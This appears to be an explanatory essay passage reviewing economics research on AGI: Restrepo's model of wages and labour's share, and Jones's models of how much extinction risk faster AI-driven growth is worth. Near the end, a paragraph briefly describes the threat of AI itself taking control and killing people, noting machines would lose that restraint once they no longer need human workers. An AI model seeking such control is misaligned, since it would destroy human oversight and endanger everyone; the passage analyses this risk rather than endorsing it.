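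A worker's wage then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace that worker. If an accountant does work that would otherwise occupy ten chips, employing her frees those chips for something else, and she earns what they produce. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would have automated their work. In Restrepo's model, doubling computing power always doubles output, so an extra chip never loses its value and wages don't fall to zero as chips become plentiful.

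Labour's share of income falls towards zero. It can be no larger than people's share of all computing power, counting each person as the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo puts that at between 10^15 and 10^18 calculations per second per person, and the world's computers at about 10^21 in total. By this count, eight billion people have thousands to millions of times the computing power of all the computers, so if AGI arrived today, labour's share could remain close to 100 percent for a while. But if the world's computing power doubled every seven months, as AI computing capacity recently has, computers would match people in about 8 to 13 years. After that, labour's share would roughly halve with each further doubling. The estimate is crude, because the brain's computing power is uncertain and factories may not be able to sustain that pace.

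Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Some workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages, so competitive employers elsewhere couldn't pay them less on average. Some workers could still lose a great deal, because the result applies only to total wages. The argument also assumes that workers need nothing except one another, but today they also use land, energy and machines that other people own. If AGI firms could outbid them for these, workers in the zone could no longer earn their old wages. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and other scarce resources.

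Wages on the way to this future depend on what limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, each new ability spreads at once, and workers can suddenly lose much of their pay, as in the two-task example. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks can't yet be automated would earn unusually high wages.

When AGI also does science, Restrepo finds that

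growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

With β at 3 and computing power growing by 6 percent a year, output grows by 8 percent a year even if the population is shrinking. Restrepo's equations imply that wages in this version rise with technology, by 2 percent a year in this example, the long-run American rate. Labour's share still halves about every 12 years. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) write in *Discussion*, a response to the paper, that AGI can separate economic growth from human labour. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If people still had to build the chips and power stations, a shrinking population would limit that growth too.

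Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) examines whether labour's share of income has to vanish, as it does in all the standard models. The usual reasoning is that if machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. This could be avoided if people spent a growing part of their income on things they want from a human being. Chess fans, for example, still follow human champions, even though computers have played better than any person for decades.

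Restrepo doubts that people will insist on human workers. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a machine knew you perfectly, never tired and was as skilled as the best therapists in the world. He also asks whether you would keep a sick child from the best available doctor because it was a machine and lacked the human touch. His examples are persuasive where people care about the result, but less so for sport, live music or friendship, where a person's involvement is part of what people want. If people spent 30 percent of their income on such things, workers would receive roughly 30 percent of all income or more, however many machines there were.

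Restrepo's title refers to a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy hardly anything would change. Charles Jones is more cheerful, noting that people already work less as they get richer and that many enjoy retirement. But retired people usually have pensions. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, so a comfortable life without work would depend on owning capital or receiving a share of other people's. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns.

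### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also empty the planet by killing everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year that people use it. They choose how many years to use it, and if they survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

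Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth from AI ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. People should therefore start using AI. As they become richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop once the left side reaches 10.

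How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (the θ of Jones's fertility model), or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a value of 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones finds:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
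|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side of the condition drops to 5, which is below 6, and people should never start. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The model is useful for showing how much the answer depends on them, and it would be a mistake to quote the one-in-three figure as an economist's estimate of acceptable risk.

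People would also disagree about how much extinction risk to accept, though everyone would bear that risk no matter who made the decision. With risk aversion of 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth. The limit would be 4 percent for someone who consumes half as much and less than 0.8 percent for someone who consumes twice as much.

### Why longer lives change the answer

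In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year. He also includes an immediate singularity that makes consumption infinite, and asks what happens if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

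| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7 percent risk of human extinction. On Jones's scale, being dead counts as 0, an average American's well-being is now 6, and the maximum is 7, so infinite consumption can add only one point. Without other growth, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually add most of that point anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen.

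This is why the Empty Planet matters to the decision. If the alternative to AI were complete stagnation, the economy would no longer reach that point through ordinary growth, and Jones's formula would put the acceptable risk back at one in seven. Fear of stagnation is therefore a reason to accept more risk, but not unlimited risk.

Longer lives matter more than extra consumption because a person who has enough televisions gains little from another one but still gains from another year of life. In Jones's example, the lower death rate would justify a 25 percent risk even if consumption did not rise. Conversable Economist also suggests that better health could matter more than faster economic growth.

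If people give more weight to the distant future, extinction is a greater loss and the acceptable risk of it falls, unless AI also lengthens lives. In that case, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's examples, largely because the birth rate is held constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles life expectancy, the population doubles and the acceptable risk is 50 percent. Both figures depend on counting a larger population as a gain in itself.

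Jones acknowledges that the models leave out two reasons for more caution. It may be better to wait until research has made AI safer, and many people think a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although each person's risk is the same in both cases.

In his 2026 slides, Jones instead asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk. Americans value avoiding a 1 percent chance of death at about $100,000 each, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. This estimate doesn't account for how effectively the spending would reduce the risk, but Jones still thinks spending $100 billion a year on safety in the United States, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easy to justify. AI companies have too little reason to spend that much, because most of the people they put at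 risk are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

### Harm can arrive before the benefits

In the first of Jones's models, the growth and the danger arrive at the same time, but weak links may delay the growth and make the danger arrive sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

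Disrupting one task can reduce output far more than perfecting it can raise output. In an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5, output rises by 11 percent if AI makes one task unlimited. If an attacker cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level, output falls by 47 percent, and if the attacker stops it completely, output falls to zero. Real economies can repair damage and find substitutes, so a short attack would do less harm. But an AI that is excellent at one thing could be dangerous long before AI is good enough at everything to make growth explode.

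That timing changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose weak links hold the extra growth from AI to half a percentage point a year for the first few decades. By the condition above, people should then accept a yearly extinction risk of at most 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.08 percent, compared with 1.7 percent when AI adds 10 points. The prospect of enormous growth later would raise the acceptable risk, but people could still get that growth if they waited for safer systems.

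Jones distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI itself taking control, which he compares to the arrival of an alien spaceship. Weak links offer some protection against a takeover, because machines that still need people to run power stations would harm themselves by killing those people. This protection disappears as machines take over the last human tasks, which is also when growth could accelerate most.

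### Does growth count if few people share it?

Higher GDP benefits people only if they get to use the extra output. Suppose GDP rises tenfold and the population stays the same. With risk aversion of 2, average well-being on Jones's scale rises from 6 to 6.9 if everyone shares the gain equally, but only to 6.01 if the richest 1 percent receive all of it. In that second case, taxing a tenth of the gain and dividing the revenue equally among everyone would achieve a little over half the improvement that equal sharing would. How people distribute the income from machines could therefore matter more than whether output grows tenfold or a hundredfold.

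It's harder to judge a world in which few people share the output because few people exist. On the average view, a world is better if its people are better off on average. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, so an additional happy person makes the world better even if nobody else gains. Jones's extinction models use the total view.

Today's eight billion people have an average well-being of 6, while one billion people who were 50 times as rich would average almost 7. The smaller world is therefore better on the average view, but its total well-being would be almost 7 billion, compared with 48 billion today. Because well-being can't exceed 7 per person, fewer than about 6.9 billion people could never match today's total, however rich they were. If the population fell by 1 percent a year from eight billion, it would drop below that number after about 15 years.

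The welfare function in Jones's fertility model lies between these views. It gives much less weight to population size, so a world of one billion people would be as good as today's world of eight billion if its people had only 72 percent more income. Jones's two models therefore imply very different judgments of a rich but shrinking world, and no evidence about growth can settle which is right.

Both views have consequences that many people reject. On the total view, 500 billion people with lives barely worth living would be better than eight billion living as Americans do now. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, adding happy people whose lives were slightly worse than average would be bad, and a single extremely happy person could be better than billions of moderately happy ones. Many people also think it matters how a population shrinks.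 A world where couples freely choose one child is different from one where they want two and can't afford them, even if the populations are the same size.

If nobody is left, total human welfare is zero and there is no average to calculate. Machines could go on building machines, and the equations for output would still hold. But no person would benefit, so the growth would have value only if the machines' own lives did, and none of these models includes that possibility.
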